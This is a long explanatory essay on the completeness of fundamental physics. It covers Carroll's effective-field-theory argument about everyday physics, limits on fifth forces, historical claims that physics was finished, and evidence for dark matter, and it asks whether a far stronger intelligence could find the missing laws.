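# How complete fundamental physics is, and whether a far stronger intelligence would find what is missing

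## What counts as fundamental physics, and what the question asks

Fundamental physics is the study of the basic constituents of nature and the rules they follow. Two theories currently make up nearly all of it. The Standard Model, which physicists had assembled by the early 1970s, describes the known particles and every known force except gravity. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity. Together they account for almost every laboratory measurement, but both are clearly incomplete. They contain no particle that fits dark matter (the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity), the original Standard Model gives neutrinos no mass, and nobody has a tested quantum theory of gravity for extreme energies. The question is whether a mind that reasons far better and faster than all human physicists together, artificial or not, would find what is missing.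 The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a missing law and on the conditions needed to find one.

### Particles, forces and gravity

*The Standard Model*, an explainer from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lists twelve matter particles, six quarks and six leptons. Ordinary matter is made of only three of them. Up and down quarks make up protons and neutrons, which form nuclei, and electrons around the nuclei complete the atoms. A fourth particle, the electron neutrino, barely interacts with anything. The other eight repeat this pattern of four twice, and nobody knows why. Except for the neutrinos, these eight are heavier than the first four and decay quickly.

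Particles exert forces on one another by exchanging other particles. Photons carry the electromagnetic force, which holds atoms and molecules together. Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. The W and Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The Higgs boson, which experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found in 2012, belongs to a field that gives the quarks, the electron and several other particles their masses.

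General relativity describes gravity as the curving of space and time by mass and energy. A falling body follows the straightest path through the curved region. Gravity is much weaker than the electric force, and the electric repulsion between two protons exceeds their gravitational attraction by a factor of about 10³⁶. Gravity dominates the motion of planets only because every particle adds to it, whereas positive and negative charges cancel. Physicists use the name "Core Theory" for the Standard Model combined with general relativity for weak gravitational fields.

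### Energy per particle

Every moving particle also behaves as a wave, and a wave cannot resolve detail much finer than its wavelength. The wavelength equals Planck's constant divided by the particle's momentum, so accelerating a particle shortens its wavelength. *The physicists tool*, a page on the teaching site The Particle Adventure, presents the accelerator as a device for this purpose. For particles near the speed of light, increasing the energy tenfold makes the finest detail they can resolve ten times smaller.

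The energy of each particle matters here, not the total. A speeding bullet carries far more energy than a proton in the LHC, but it spreads that energy over so many particles that each proton in it has about a hundredth of an electronvolt (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The figure for the bullet and most of those below come from Carroll (2021), *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. The expected scale of grand unification, the hypothetical merging of the three non-gravitational forces, comes from Drewes (2014), *How Many New Particles Do We Need After the Higgs Boson?* The Planck energy, around which quantum effects of gravity should become strong, comes from Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues (2005), *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters*.

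| Process or scale | Energy per particle |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 eV |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 eV |
| Freeing the electron from a hydrogen atom | 13.6 eV |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ eV |
| Single-particle collisions explored at the LHC | about 10¹¹ eV |
| Grand unification (hypothetical) | about 10²⁵ eV |
| Planck scale | 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV |

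The LHC entry is lower than the combined 10¹³ eV at which the machine has collided protons, because a proton's quarks and gluons share its energy. Carroll takes 10¹¹ eV as a reasonable value for what individual collisions have explored. The 4gravitons blog post *Light and Lens, Collider and Detector* (2021) uses the full proton energy and puts the LHC's resolution below an attometre, which is a hundred million times smaller than an atom. Carroll's more cautious energy corresponds to about two attometres. The Planck scale is about seventeen powers of ten above 10¹¹ eV, and about fifteen above the full proton energy. A law could also remain undiscovered at energies that any laboratory can reach, if it involves a force too weak for existing instruments to detect.

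### Numbers that no theory supplies

The equations of both theories contain numbers that the equations do not fix. Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, defines a theory's fundamental constants as the smallest set of parameters that the theory cannot explain, so physicists can only measure them. In the Standard Model, for example, the electron's mass equals h × v/√2, where v (about 247 billion eV) is the strength of the Higgs field in empty space and h is the strength of the electron's coupling to that field. Physicists calculate h, about 0.000003, from the measured mass. No known theory explains why h is not ten times larger.

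The proton's mass, by contrast, can be calculated, though the calculation is hard. The masses of its three quarks add up to about one per cent of the total, and nearly all the rest follows from the strong force that binds them.

Constants with units, such as the speed of light, partly reflect the human choice of metres and seconds. The interesting ones are pure numbers, such as the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The total depends on which constants are included. Uzan counts 19, plus at least seven more if neutrinos have mass. *How fundamental are fundamental constants?* (2014) gives 20, because it adds the cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space. Baez (2011), in *How Many Fundamental Constants Are There?*, counts 26 by including the neutrino numbers and the cosmological constant and leaving out one parameter that experiments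 cannot tell from zero. Tegmark and colleagues count 31, with 26 for particle physics and five for the contents and early ripples of the universe. These differences do not reflect any disagreement about the physics. The total could still fall if the three non-gravitational forces turn out to be one force at high energy, because a single number would then replace their three separate strengths.

### A law, a consequence or a fact

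Suppose a headline announces a discovery in physics. It could mean any of three things.

It could mean a fundamental law, a rule about the basic constituents of nature that nobody can derive from another known rule. The law of gravity is one. Quevedo and Schachner (2024), in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model*, explain that special relativity and quantum mechanics together can yield general relativity, given a massless particle with two units of spin. But the argument does not establish that such a particle exists or how strongly it interacts, and people had to learn those things by observing how objects fall. A law can also stop counting as fundamental. Newton's law of gravity was considered fundamental until 1915 and is now an approximation to Einstein's. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive decay also lost that status once physicists understood the decays as exchanges of W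 bosons.

Superconductivity is a derived principle, a regularity that follows from known laws. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance when cold enough. Physicists had the quantum rules for electrons and nuclei by the late 1920s, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer didn't work out how those rules produce the effect until 1957. Their explanation needed no new force. A mind with enough calculating power could in principle have predicted superconductivity from the rules of the 1920s, without experiments on cold metals.

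A new planet is a particular fact, because no law fixes how many planets the Sun has. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by following irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and the discovery left Newton's law of gravitation unchanged. People have mistaken particular facts for consequences of a law before. Tegmark and colleagues recount that Ptolemy and others looked for a law behind circular orbits, which Kepler and Newton reclassified as products of initial conditions. Tegmark and colleagues suggest that some of today's constants could be reclassified in the same way, if they vary between regions of space too large for their inhabitants to see across.

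An odd measurement alone does not show whether the explanation is an unknown fact or a new law. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, tried the same method on a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and proposed another unseen planet. No such planet existed, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until general relativity. A new species of particle counts as a law in this scheme because it adds a field and its interactions to the equations, while a particular cloud of such particles is a fact.

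### What fraction of physics is known?

Measuring the completeness of physics as the fraction of its laws that we have found requires knowing the total number of laws, including those nobody has found. There may be no final number, since University of Southampton course notes raise the possibility of a "Russian doll" universe, in which every constituent contains smaller ones without end.

Counting phenomena makes physics look nearly complete. Drewes listed only four observed facts that the Standard Model and general relativity together could not explain. But the percentage they explain depends on how we count the phenomena, since chemistry might count as one or as several million.

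The fraction of the energy range that physicists have explored can't show how complete physics is, because it depends on how the range is counted. Experiments have explored particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ eV, and the Planck scale is near 10²⁸ eV. That is about 40 per cent of the range if it is counted in powers of ten from 1 eV upwards, but only about one part in 10¹⁷ if it is counted in electronvolts. Nothing in physics makes either way of counting the right one, and taking the Planck scale as the top of the range is itself an assumption.

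The familiar figure that 95 per cent of the universe is unknown is sound as a measure of energy content, but a large share of the energy need not require a large share of the laws. In the densities that Tegmark and colleagues compiled, ordinary matter has a share of 0.023, cold dark matter 0.12 and dark energy (whatever drives the accelerating expansion of the universe) 0.34, in common units, so ordinary matter makes up a little under 5 per cent of the total. Dark energy, about 70 per cent of the content, might need only one number, the cosmological constant, which general relativity already has room for. Drewes leaves cosmic acceleration off his list of unexplained facts for this reason. Neutrinos, by contrast, make up at most about 2 per cent of the content on the 2005 figures, but their masses bring in at least seven new constants.

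The percentage also changes over time while the laws of physics do not, so it doesn't measure how complete physics is. Matter becomes less dense as the universe expands, whereas the density of a cosmological constant stays the same. When distances between galaxies were a tenth of what they are now, matter was a thousand times denser, dark energy was negligible, and the dark share of the total was about 84 per cent by the same arithmetic.

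### What has to hold before anyone finds a law

For someone to find a missing law, the law has to exist and leave evidence. Somebody has to be able to collect that evidence, and it has to favour the law over its rivals. Some mind also has to conceive of the law, calculate its consequences and choose to look for them.

There may or may not be a deeper rule that fixes the value of the fine-structure constant, about 1/137. Baez says most physicists would like a theory that calculates all the constants, but calls this "merely a dream" for now. If no such rule exists, failing to find one doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

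A law can also exist without producing any effect we can observe. Drewes points out that we may never notice some phenomena because they are too far away, interact too weakly with known particles, occur only at very short distances or happened too long ago. Some weakly interacting particles can be detected, though. Carroll estimates that about one of the roughly 10²¹ neutrinos that pass through a human body in a lifetime interacts with it. Wolfgang Pauli predicted the neutrino in 1930, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956 with a large detector beside a nuclear reactor. Carroll thinks single gravitons, the particles that should carry gravity, interact far too weakly to be detected.

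Neutrino masses show that physicists can have evidence of missing physics without knowing which theory explains it. Experiments have established that neutrinos change type in flight, which requires at least two of them to have mass. Several mechanisms could produce these masses. If the true one operates near 10²⁵ eV, Drewes expects that physicists will most likely never be able to study it, because that energy is about fourteen powers of ten beyond what colliders have explored. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well.

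Physicists can also fail to recognize a correct theory or the evidence for a new particle, and Quevedo and Schachner give several examples. Pauli worked out the type of theory that now describes the strong and weak forces but did not publish it, because it seemed to predict massless particles that nobody had seen. Steven Weinberg's 1967 paper unifying the weak and electromagnetic forces got almost no attention for four years, until Gerard 't Hooft proved that such theories give finite, usable answers. Several groups came across the positron, the electron's antiparticle, but most of them either did not appreciate what they had found or reported it too late. A stronger intelligence would have its clearest advantage in avoiding failures like these. It could also help collect the traces a law leaves by designing better instruments, and help separate them from a rival's by noticing which measurement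 would distinguish the two. But it could not change whether the law exists or leaves a trace at all.

### "Probably" and "necessarily"

The claim that a stronger intelligence would probably find the missing laws needs quite different support from the claim that it would necessarily find them, though the two can sound like cautious and bold versions of one claim. "Necessarily" covers every way the world could be, so one possible world in which a condition for finding the laws fails is enough to refute the second claim, however unlikely that world is.

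Suppose world A contains only the known laws, and world B contains the same laws plus one particle so heavy that nothing within reach can produce it, with effects at lower energies too small for any instrument to register. Every observation comes out the same in both worlds, so a mind that reasons from its observations reaches the same conclusion in both. Whether it concludes that the extra particle exists or that it doesn't, it is wrong in one of them. More reasoning power would not help it find the missing law, although it could sensibly assign a probability to each world.

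One could object that B might be impossible for some deep reason, so that pure thought would rule it out. Quevedo and Schachner give this some support when they stress how rigid the Standard Model is, since careless changes to its particles' charges make the mathematics inconsistent. Yet they also call it one of an infinite number of possible field theories, so consistency, as far as anyone has shown, still allows many possible worlds. A defender of "necessarily" could instead consider only worlds where every law leaves reachable and distinctive traces, but that assumes what is in dispute. Drewes is more careful, and says that a complete and testable theory can be found only "if nature is kind enough" to keep the explanations within reach of instruments.

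Even if a stronger intelligence would not necessarily find the missing laws, it might still probably find them, depending on how likely each condition is to hold. The probability also depends on whether the claim is about finding some missing laws or all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten laws are missing, and that for each one the four conditions after existence hold with probability 0.9, each given the ones before. The chance of finding any particular law is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the ten cases are independent, finding at least one is nearly certain, while the chance of finding all ten is about 1.5 per cent. Real cases would not be independent, since one new accelerator could reveal several laws, and several others could be detectable only at the same unreachable energy. This would bring the chances of finding at least one law and finding all ten closer together.

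## Why the known laws appear complete for ordinary matter

Everything people ordinarily touch, eat or build seems to follow the Core Theory. Carroll argues that this will stay true whatever physicists discover later, because any missing particle or force must be too heavy, too weak or too rare to affect ordinary matter. He first made the claim in a 2010 Preposterous Universe blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, and set out the technical argument in 2021. If he is right, a stronger intelligence studying ordinary materials could find many derived principles but no new fundamental law.

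The claim covers only the fundamental laws. In a follow-up post, *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life* (Preposterous Universe, 2010), Carroll compares physicists who know these laws but cannot yet explain high-temperature superconductors or consciousness to someone who knows the rules of chess but is not a grandmaster. He excludes black holes, the early universe and dark matter from everyday physics, but includes sunlight and therefore the nuclear reactions that produce it.

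The 2021 argument has five premises:

1. At everyday energies, nature follows an effective field theory, a quantum theory of fields that is accurate below a stated energy whatever happens above it.
2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it agrees with every measurement in the everyday range.
3. It could fail there in only two ways. The known fields could behave differently from what physicists believe, or a field could be missing.
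4. Any change in the known fields large enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments also limit such changes.
5. Experiments show that any missing field is too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.

Carroll concludes that there is good reason to think the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. He does not call this a proof.

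### How unknown physics reduces to a few numbers

Every calculation in physics leaves things out. Koren (2020), in *The Hierarchy Problem*, gives the example of a student who can ignore both the atoms in a ball and the expansion of the universe when studying how the ball rolls down a ramp. Quantum theory seems to rule out such omissions, because calculating a process means adding up contributions from every particle that could briefly appear along the way, including undiscovered ones.

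*Gravitons and pions* (Donoghue, 2019) explains why physicists can still calculate the sum. The uncertainty principle allows a particle too heavy for the available energy to appear only for an extremely short time, so it travels almost no distance. At low energy, its whole effect looks like an interaction at a single point. Physicists can therefore write down every possible interaction at a point, give each an unknown strength, and measure the strengths that matter.

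Radioactive decay is a useful example because physicists now know both the low-energy theory and the fuller one. In the fuller theory, the exchange of a W boson of mass M contributes a factor 1/(M² − q²), where q measures the energy and momentum that the W carries. When q is much smaller than M, this factor becomes

1/M² × (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory of 1934 amounts to the first term. Fermi needed one measured number, the strength of the interaction, and did not have to know that W bosons existed. The W's mass is about 8 × 10¹⁰ eV and a typical decay releases about 10⁶ eV, so the second term changes the result by about two parts in ten billion.

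The same pattern holds when nobody knows the fuller theory. For a simple field φ, Carroll writes the potential energy as

½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particle, Λ is the cutoff and each c is a pure number. The series has infinitely many terms, all of which must have the same units, so each extra power of φ brings another power of Λ into the denominator. At an energy E per particle, the φ⁶ term matters less than the φ⁴ term by a factor of roughly (E/Λ)². The Core Theory already includes every term its symmetries allow that has no Λ in the denominator.

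Carroll sets the cutoff at 10¹¹ eV, the energy that collider experiments have explored thoroughly. For everyday processes he takes a generous upper bound of 10⁹ eV, since even the reactions in the Sun involve 10⁸ eV or less. At that bound, E/Λ is one hundredth and the φ⁶ term is suppressed by a factor of 10⁴. In chemistry, at around 10 eV, the term is suppressed by a factor of 10²⁰.

His bound is slightly too low for one everyday phenomenon. Muons from cosmic rays constantly pass through everyone, reaching the ground with about 4 × 10⁹ eV on average. When such a muon hits a proton at rest, about 3 × 10⁹ eV is available to the collision. That exceeds his bound of 10⁹ eV but is far below the cutoff, so the argument still holds.

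The argument is weaker where it assumes that the c's are of order one, which physicists call naturalness. The same kind of expectation led many physicists to predict new particles at the LHC, but none of these has appeared. Koren thinks gravity requires effective field theory to break down somewhere, and he suggests that it may be doing so there. Donoghue, however, says that an effective field theory does not need naturalness and works with whatever values experiments find.

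To alter chemistry by one per cent, c₆ would need to be about 10¹⁸. The effect of the term it multiplies grows with the square of the energy, so at 10¹⁰ eV it would be 10¹⁶ times as strong as the ordinary interaction, and physicists would have noticed that at colliders decades ago.

The argument also needs a reason to think that nature follows a theory of this kind. Carroll relies on Steven Weinberg, who argued that four assumptions are enough: quantum mechanics, special relativity, the independence of widely separated experiments, and the existence of particles at low energy. Nobody has proved this rigorously, and Weinberg called it a "folk theorem". The arguments for it also apply only when fields are fairly weak, which excludes black holes.

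The known fields could emerge from something quite different, much as a field emerges in a crystal, and the Core Theory would still work at low energy. Donoghue points out that a crystal's vibrations obey the equations of a massless field. They also have a symmetry like that of special relativity, with the speed of sound in place of the speed of light, although neither the field nor the symmetry exists among the individual atoms.

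Gravity fits the scheme well enough for physicists to calculate the leading quantum correction to Newton's law. Donoghue gives it as a fraction 41/(10π) × Għ/(c³r²) of the ordinary attraction, where G is Newton's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c is the speed of light and r is the distance. Unknown high-energy physics cannot change this result. At the size of an atom the fraction is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, so physicists don't need a full theory of quantum gravity to explain atoms.

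All this makes the Core Theory reliable, but it also leaves the high-energy theory underdetermined, because very different high-energy theories can agree on the few numbers that low-energy experiments measure. A stronger intelligence could extract more from precise measurements than human physicists do, since the suppressed terms are small but not zero. In chemistry, though, it would have to detect effects of about one part in 10²⁰.

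### Undiscovered particles

A particle could be light enough to exist all around us and still have escaped notice. If an unknown particle X passed through ordinary matter and pushed on electrons, it would need a force to do so, and a particle Y to carry that force.

In quantum field theory, an incoming particle is mathematically equivalent to an outgoing antiparticle. Because of this property, called crossing symmetry, a single function, evaluated at different energies, describes both the push on the electron and an event in which an electron and a positron annihilate into a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X. So if X can push an electron, colliding electrons with positrons can produce X, provided the collision has enough energy to create two particles of X's mass.

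X would leave no track in a detector, but it could still be detected through the decay of the Z boson. The more kinds of particle a Z can turn into, the sooner it decays, and by the uncertainty principle a shorter lifetime means a wider spread of energy. Physicists measured this spread precisely at the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), the LHC's predecessor at CERN. They expressed the share of invisible decays as a number of light neutrino types, which Carroll cites as 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

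The number of light neutrino types inferred from Z boson decays is about two standard errors below 3, the number of known types. If there were a fourth light type with the usual interactions, the measurement would be more than 120 standard errors too low. Carroll takes the result to exclude any unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, that interacts with known matter particles at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact far too rarely to affect a human body, so a particle in this mass range that interacts even more weakly would be irrelevant to everyday life.

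The neutrino count is less direct evidence about an X that interacts only through its own force and not the weak force, because a Z would not decay directly into it. Carroll argues that Z decays would still produce X through short-lived intermediate particles, but less often. Other collider searches are better suited to this case. In some, physicists look for collisions that produce a visible photon and have missing energy, which an unseen pair of X particles could have carried away.

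Particles heavier than about 10¹¹ eV could be beyond the reach of present accelerators. If they are stable and fill the space around us, their total mass cannot exceed that of dark matter without contradicting astronomical measurements. Carroll calculates that the number of such particles in a litre of space in the Solar System is at most about 3 × 10¹¹ eV divided by the particle's mass. For a mass of 10¹² eV, that is at most about one particle in every three litres, or twenty in a human body. By comparison, a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules.

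### Undiscovered forces

A force can be noticeable even when its carrier is undetectable. Gravity, for example, holds people to the ground although nobody has detected a graviton. A fifth force might also have too short a range to disturb the planets. A force's range is inversely proportional to its carrier's mass, and a carrier of 1 eV gives a range of about 0.2 micrometres. Carroll concentrates on ranges above one micrometre, because most human cells are between 10 and 100 micrometres across.

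Experimenters usually describe such a force as a change to the gravitational energy of two masses:

V = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × (1 + α e^(−r/λ)).

The number α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ is its range. The force may act more strongly on some materials than on others. But its source has to be some combination of electrons, protons and neutrons, so experimenters can cover the possibilities by comparing materials that contain them in different proportions.

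Carroll took his limits from data collected in a 2009 review. At ranges of 1 millimetre and above, any fifth force had to be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. At 100 micrometres, it had to be weaker than gravity. At 1 micrometre, the data allowed a force 10⁹ times as strong as gravity, which is still only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

The limits have since improved. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) reports that any new force with a range of centimetres must be less than 10⁻⁴ times as strong as gravity. At shorter distances, *Sub-millimeter Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-square Law* (Hoyle, Kapner and colleagues) had ruled out new forces as strong as gravity only for ranges of at least 197 micrometres. *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (Lee, Adelberger and colleagues, 2020) lowered that figure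 to 38.6 micrometres.

Lee and her or his co-workers' apparatus shows why such progress is slow.

Their team hung a thin platinum disc from a fibre 83 centimetres long and rotated a second platinum disc beneath it. Both discs had patterns of holes that repeated 18 and 120 times around the circle. The lower disc's gravity therefore twisted the upper one back and forth 18 and 120 times per revolution, which made the signal easy to separate from most disturbances. The team varied the gap from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres. A fifth force would have made the twist change with distance differently from what Newton's law predicts.

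A gold-coated foil 10 micrometres thick, stretched between the discs, blocked electric forces. It could not block the slight magnetism that stray fields induced in the platinum, so Lee and colleagues measured the magnetic effect, about 1 per cent of the 120-fold signal, and subtracted it. Newton's law then fitted the data very well. They also tried adding a fifth force at each of 66 ranges, but it never improved the fit significantly.

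In *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation*, Venugopalan, Hardy and colleagues (2024) searched for new forces using microscopic spheres held up by laser light. They found that any new force can be at most about 10⁷ times as strong as gravity at a range of 5 micrometres, and nearly 10⁶ times as strong at 10 micrometres and above.

Below a micrometre, the main obstacle to detecting a new force is the Casimir force, an attraction between uncharged surfaces that comes from fluctuating electromagnetic fields. No shield can block it, so Ricardo Decca's group cancelled it by holding a small gold-coated sphere above a rotating disc with alternating sections of gold and silicon, all under one thin layer of gold. The Casimir force depends almost entirely on that top layer, so it stayed the same as the disc turned. A new force that acts on mass would have been stronger over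 the gold sections, because gold is much denser than silicon. According to Murata and colleagues, the experiment improved the group's earlier limit on such a force by a factor of about a thousand at ranges near 0.1 micrometres.

Neutron stars provide a limit at still shorter ranges. If protons and neutrons could emit an unknown light particle, old neutron stars would lose energy faster and be dimmer than they are. Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues (2025), in *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling*, simulated the cooling of five stars between about 350,000 and 850,000 years old and found no sign of extra energy loss. They concluded that any force such a particle carries between protons and neutrons can be at most about 4 × 10¹⁰ times as strong as gravity. Uncertainty about nuclear forces could change this limit by a factor of four to nine, but it would still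 be far stricter than the laboratory limit at atomic distances, which is around 10³⁰ times gravity.

| Range of the force | Limit that Carroll gives | Newer results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre and above | 10⁻³ of gravity | 10⁻⁴ of gravity at centimetre ranges |
| 100 micrometres | weaker than gravity | a force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 micrometres |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ times gravity | tighter Casimir limits, especially near 0.1 micrometres |
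| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism, or about 10³⁰ times gravity | far tighter for forces on protons and neutrons, from neutron stars |

### The largest permitted force between two beads

A force 10⁹ times as strong as gravity may still be hard to notice between small objects. Two plastic beads, each one micrometre across and as dense as water, have masses of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms each. When their centres are two micrometres apart, the gravitational attraction between them is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ newtons, so a force 10⁹ times as strong would be about 5 × 10⁻²¹ newtons.

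A fifth force with a range of one micrometre and the full strength that Carroll's figure allows would equal gravity multiplied by α(1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ), which follows from the formula for the energy. With α = 10⁹ and r/λ = 2, the multiplier is about 4 × 10⁸, so the new force would be about 2 × 10⁻²¹ newtons.

If each bead carries one extra electron, the electric repulsion between them is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, or 30,000 times the new force. Even beads with no net charge attract each other, because the charges within their atoms fluctuate. By a rough estimate, this attraction is at least a thousand times as strong as the new force. At room temperature, the typical energy of a bead's random motion is about two million times the energy needed to move it one micrometre against the new force.

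Electric effects therefore explain both why the limits are so loose at short range and why the forces they permit have no practical effect on ordinary matter. In a chaotic system such as the weather, even a tiny push from such a force can eventually change the outcome, but stray charges and heat constantly supply far larger pushes, so the new force would add no recognizable pattern.

### Earlier claims that physics was nearly finished

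Physicists have made claims that sound like Carroll's before. Science 2.0's *why physicists are smug* reports that in 1878 the Munich professor Philipp von Jolly advised Max Planck against studying physics, saying that almost everything had been discovered and only a few unimportant holes remained. Planck went on to start the quantum revolution. The date is doubtful, since Planck entered the university in 1874, and the evidence for the remark is Planck's recollection about fifty years later.

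In a speech in Chicago in 1894, Albert Michelson warned that nobody could safely rule out further marvels, but said that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been established. He also passed on another physicist's remark that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place.

In a 1900 lecture, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The other was that the accepted theory of heat gave wrong values for the heat capacities of gases. Physicists needed relativity to explain the first and quantum mechanics to explain the second. Historians have found no record of Kelvin's supposed announcement that year that there was nothing new left to discover.

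Stephen Hawking suggested in his 1980 inaugural lecture at Cambridge that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century, but they did not. His prediction was much broader than Carroll's because it included quantum gravity and the origin of the universe.

A closer parallel would be a past claim about everyday matter alone. Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) suggests that leading thinkers could have made such a claim at many points in history, including in ancient Greece and after Newton. Carroll answers that the physics of a century ago plainly could not explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010) replies that in 1880, although people didn't fully understand those things, they had no clear evidence that Newton's and Maxwell's laws couldn't explain them.

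Physics in 1880 had more known problems than this suggests. A commenter on Preposterous Universe points out that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was already too short for geologists and biologists, and that physicists still disagreed about whether atoms existed. James Clerk Maxwell had recognized the problem with heat capacities by 1875. The objection still has some merit, because few people at the time could have told which of these problems would require new fundamental laws.

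Science 2.0 proposes that the direction of time, which people take for granted today, might turn out to be a similar clue. Eggs break and never reassemble, and physicists trace this to the unusually orderly state of the early universe, which nobody has explained. Carroll replies that the Big Bang lies outside everyday experience. His reply works for the narrow claim, since the known laws account for broken eggs once that starting state is given. But the laws then count as "complete" even though the starting conditions are unexplained.

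His main reply to the historical objection is that Newton's theory gave no indication of where it would fail. Before anyone tested it, the law of gravity might have broken down for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter. An effective field theory, by contrast, includes a range of energies in which it should hold.

Fermi's theory of radioactive decay supports him. At collision energies of several hundred billion eV, it gives impossible probabilities greater than one, so physicists knew that something new had to appear below that energy. In 1983 they found the W boson, with a mass of about 80 billion eV. Fermi's theory remains an excellent approximation for ordinary radioactive decay.

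But the cutoff covers only heavy unknown particles. The Core Theory's equations don't rule out a light particle that interacts very weakly, so Carroll has to rely on the fifth-force experiments there. In this he is more like Newton's followers, who trusted the law of gravity where they had tested it, though he has much better data and a theory that narrows down what to look for.

His argument also supports the Core Theory's predictions more strongly than the theory's picture of the world. General relativity barely changed the predicted path of a cannonball, but it replaced the force of gravity with curved space and time. Carroll predicted in Discover that people a thousand years from now will still think of everyday things as made of electrons, protons and neutrons. That may well be true, but effective field theory alone does not guarantee it. In Donoghue's example of crystal vibrations,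 accurate equations describe fields that do not exist at a deeper level.

### The loopholes Carroll admits

The argument assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality, and nothing in these assumptions shows where they might fail. Carroll lists three ways the world could fall outside them or outside physics altogether.

In an effective field theory, the field around an object is the sum of the fields of its particles, but forces might instead depend on how the particles are arranged. Carroll imagines a force that is absent when electrons, protons and neutrons form a cantaloupe but present when the same particles form a human brain. He knows of no careful investigation of this idea and sees little motivation for one. The short-range tests do not exclude such a force, since they used metal discs and glass or sapphire spheres. Quantum entanglement is not evidence for it, because the Core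 Theory already predicts the correlations that entanglement produces between distant particles, and nobody can use those correlations to exert a force.

The outcomes of quantum measurements might also follow a hidden pattern. Under the standard rule, the probability of each outcome is the squared size of a number called its amplitude, and the result is otherwise random. Roger Penrose and others have proposed that the process has more structure and that this structure plays a part in consciousness.

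Experiments can in principle test whether the probabilities are slightly wrong, but a small bias is hard to detect. Detecting a shift of one part in a million in a 50-50 outcome would take at least a few hundred billion repetitions, each with the same starting conditions. Physicists can arrange that for photons, but nobody can put a living brain into the same quantum state twice. Present tests could therefore miss a bias that occurred only in brains, though no known feature of brains requires one.

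The last loophole is that something non-physical might influence matter. Carroll assumes from the start that nothing does, so his argument is not independent evidence for that assumption. His conclusion that there is no life after death, for example, relies on the assumption as well as on the physics.

A non-physical cause that affected behaviour would have to change how particles in the body move. The Core Theory has a definite equation for that motion, and Carroll asks anyone who believes in such a cause to say how the equation should change and what would happen to conservation of energy. A critic could fairly answer that people may have evidence for a cause before they have an equation for it, as they did with magnetism. That evidence would have to be a measurable departure from the known laws in living tissue, and nobody has reliably measured one.

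## What the known laws leave unexplained

The Core Theory seems to cover everything in a kitchen or a human body, but not everything observed in astronomy and neutrino experiments. It cannot account for dark matter, the masses of neutrinos or the excess of matter over antimatter, which are the best evidence that something is missing. Much weaker evidence comes from theories that contradict each other only under conditions nobody has observed, and from constants whose values look odd. Some measurements also disagree slightly with predictions, but the list of these changes over time, and some of the most famous are no longer on it.

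### Observations that the known laws cannot fit

A body in a circular orbit at distance r around a mass M moves at speed √(GM/r), so stars and gas far outside the bright part of a galaxy should move more slowly the farther out they are. From the 1970s on, Vera Rubin, Kent Ford and others found that their speeds stay roughly constant. The mass inside each orbit must therefore keep growing in proportion to r, in regions that give off almost no light. Clusters of galaxies also bend the light of objects behind them far more than their stars and gas could.

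The cosmic microwave background (CMB), light that has travelled since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, gives independent evidence for dark matter. Its temperature varies across the sky by only about one part in 100,000, because the pressure of light had kept ordinary matter smooth. Distances have since grown by a factor of about 1,100, and gravity makes small differences in density grow about as fast as distances do. On its own, ordinary matter would today vary in density by a few per cent at most, which is too little for galaxies to form. Light exerts no pressure on dark matter, so dark matter could clump earlier and then pull ordinary matter in.

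No known particle can account for dark matter. The amount of deuterium that formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang shows that atoms make up only about a sixth of all matter. Neutrinos are too light, and they move too fast to have gathered into small galaxies. Black holes formed in the first second of the universe could account for dark matter without any new particle, and observations still allow this if each has about the mass of an asteroid. But something would have had to compress parts of the early universe enough to form them, and most proposals use a new field for that.

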